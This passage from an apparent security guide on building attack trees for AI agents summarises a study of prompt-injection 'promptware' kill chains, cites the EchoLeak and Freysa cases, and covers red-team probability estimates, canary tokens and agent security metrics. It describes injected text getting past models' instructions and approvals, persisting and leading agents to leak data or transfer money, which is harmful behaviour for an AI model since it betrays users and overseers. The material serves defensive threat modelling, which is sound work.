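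Records of past attacks can at least show which steps a tree should contain. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Bruce Schneier, whose article popularised attack trees, is a co-author. They argue that injected text now behaves like malware, call it promptware, and divide its progress into seven stages. The counts below come from their case-by-case table.

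| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's training, its instructions or an approval step | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory, a mailbox or another store | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
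| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets data, money, control or some other result | 36 |

No case included more than five of the seven stages. Four or more stages appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. That makes 22 cases in total, although the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction gives at least fifteen.

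The trend towards longer attacks is probably real, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of which were demonstrations by researchers, and by 2026 a researcher needs something more elaborate than a hijacked chatbot to get attention. The counts also depend on how they classify the steps. They count a persistence stage in EchoLeak because the email stayed in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, although the attack never wrote anything to Copilot's memory. They acknowledge that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp.

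An attack with more stages doesn't necessarily do more harm. The November 2024 attack described as the first to cause real financial loss had only three stages. Somebody got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency, and the attack involved no persistence and no spread to other systems.

Reconnaissance and command and control, the two rarest stages, are the hardest to model in an attack tree. In reconnaissance, the injected text can make the model look for files, tools and data stores and then choose a target, so the attacker doesn't have to know the system in advance. The analyst can't draw that choice as a fixed sequence, though the tree can still cover the possible targets. In command and control, the attacker can change the instructions after the first success. Brodt and colleagues say that this requires both persistence and a way to fetch untrusted text from the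 internet. A tree can represent these requirements as an AND node, since blocking either one stops command and control. Their review of defences has no separate section on either stage, but it says that injection filters can also act against command and control.

A team can check a finished tree against the seven stages. If the tree for the inbox assistant has nothing about persistence, somebody should explain why a stored email or note can't bring the attack back. The team can use the counts to help decide which branches to draw first, but not to estimate probabilities. The list leaves out failed attempts, so "17 out of 36" doesn't mean an attacker has a 47% chance of achieving persistence.

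### Test results, tracking and metrics

Red-team tests can supply some of those probabilities, and a team with few results can combine them with its own judgement. Suppose the experts put a leaf at 10% and trust that guess about as much as they would trust ten trials, one of them successful. The team then makes 100 attempts, and two succeed. The new estimate is

(1 + 2) / (10 + 100) ≈ 2.7%.

The experts' guess still affects the estimate, but much less than the data does. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which Anthropic's computer-use results show is risky. If the 100 attempts were 20 rewordings in each of five scenarios, they may give little more information than five independent trials. Two successes in the same scenario would then count as one success in five trials, and the estimate would be (1 + 1) / (10 + 5) ≈ 13%.

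Tests can't reveal a flow that the test copy doesn't have, so the team also needs to monitor the real system. The labels in an information-flow design enforce rules, but they also record where a stranger's text went, even if the diagram had no arrow there. If the records show text from an outside email in a calendar invitation, the team has found a path to add to the attack tree.

Brodt and colleagues review two forms of tracking that require fewer resources. A canary token is a unique string that the team hides among sensitive data to trigger an alarm if it appears in outgoing text. A replication detector compares what the agent writes with what it has read, to catch a message that copies itself from one mailbox to the next. Both act only after the agent has read the data or the hostile message. An agent that summarises a customer table in its own words may also leave out the canary, so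 the alarm would not go off.

This tracking depends on traffic passing through a point where software can inspect it. Text sent through an unsanctioned message board would probably arrive without labels, and the receiving agent's software could not identify its author. The best default is to treat unlabelled text as hostile.

Dehghantanha proposes seven security metrics that a team could compute from an agent's run records: unsafe action rate, policy adherence rate, privilege escalation distance, retrieval risk score, time-to-contain, out-of-role action rate and cost-exploit susceptibility. They come with a conceptual design for a testing system, so they are proposals more than established measures. For an attack tree, the unsafe action rate looks the most immediately useful, because it could help check a calculated value against what the agent does. The out-of-role action rate might give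 early warning of a flow missing from the diagram, such as a triage agent that starts editing accounts.

Like injection rates, rates of unsafe actions don't show how the events were spread across sessions. Ten unsafe actions in 10,000 are 0.1%, whether they happened in ten unrelated runs or one after another in a single hijacked session. Only the second pattern looks like a successful chain, so the team should also report the share of sessions with at least one unsafe action and the largest number of unsafe actions in any session.

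A tree of probabilities leaves out time-to-contain, which affects how much data a leak exposes. Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of a leak, and a leak in either would export 100 customer records a minute. If the company stops the leak after five minutes, it loses 500 records, but if the leak runs from Friday evening to Monday morning, it could lose more than 350,000.
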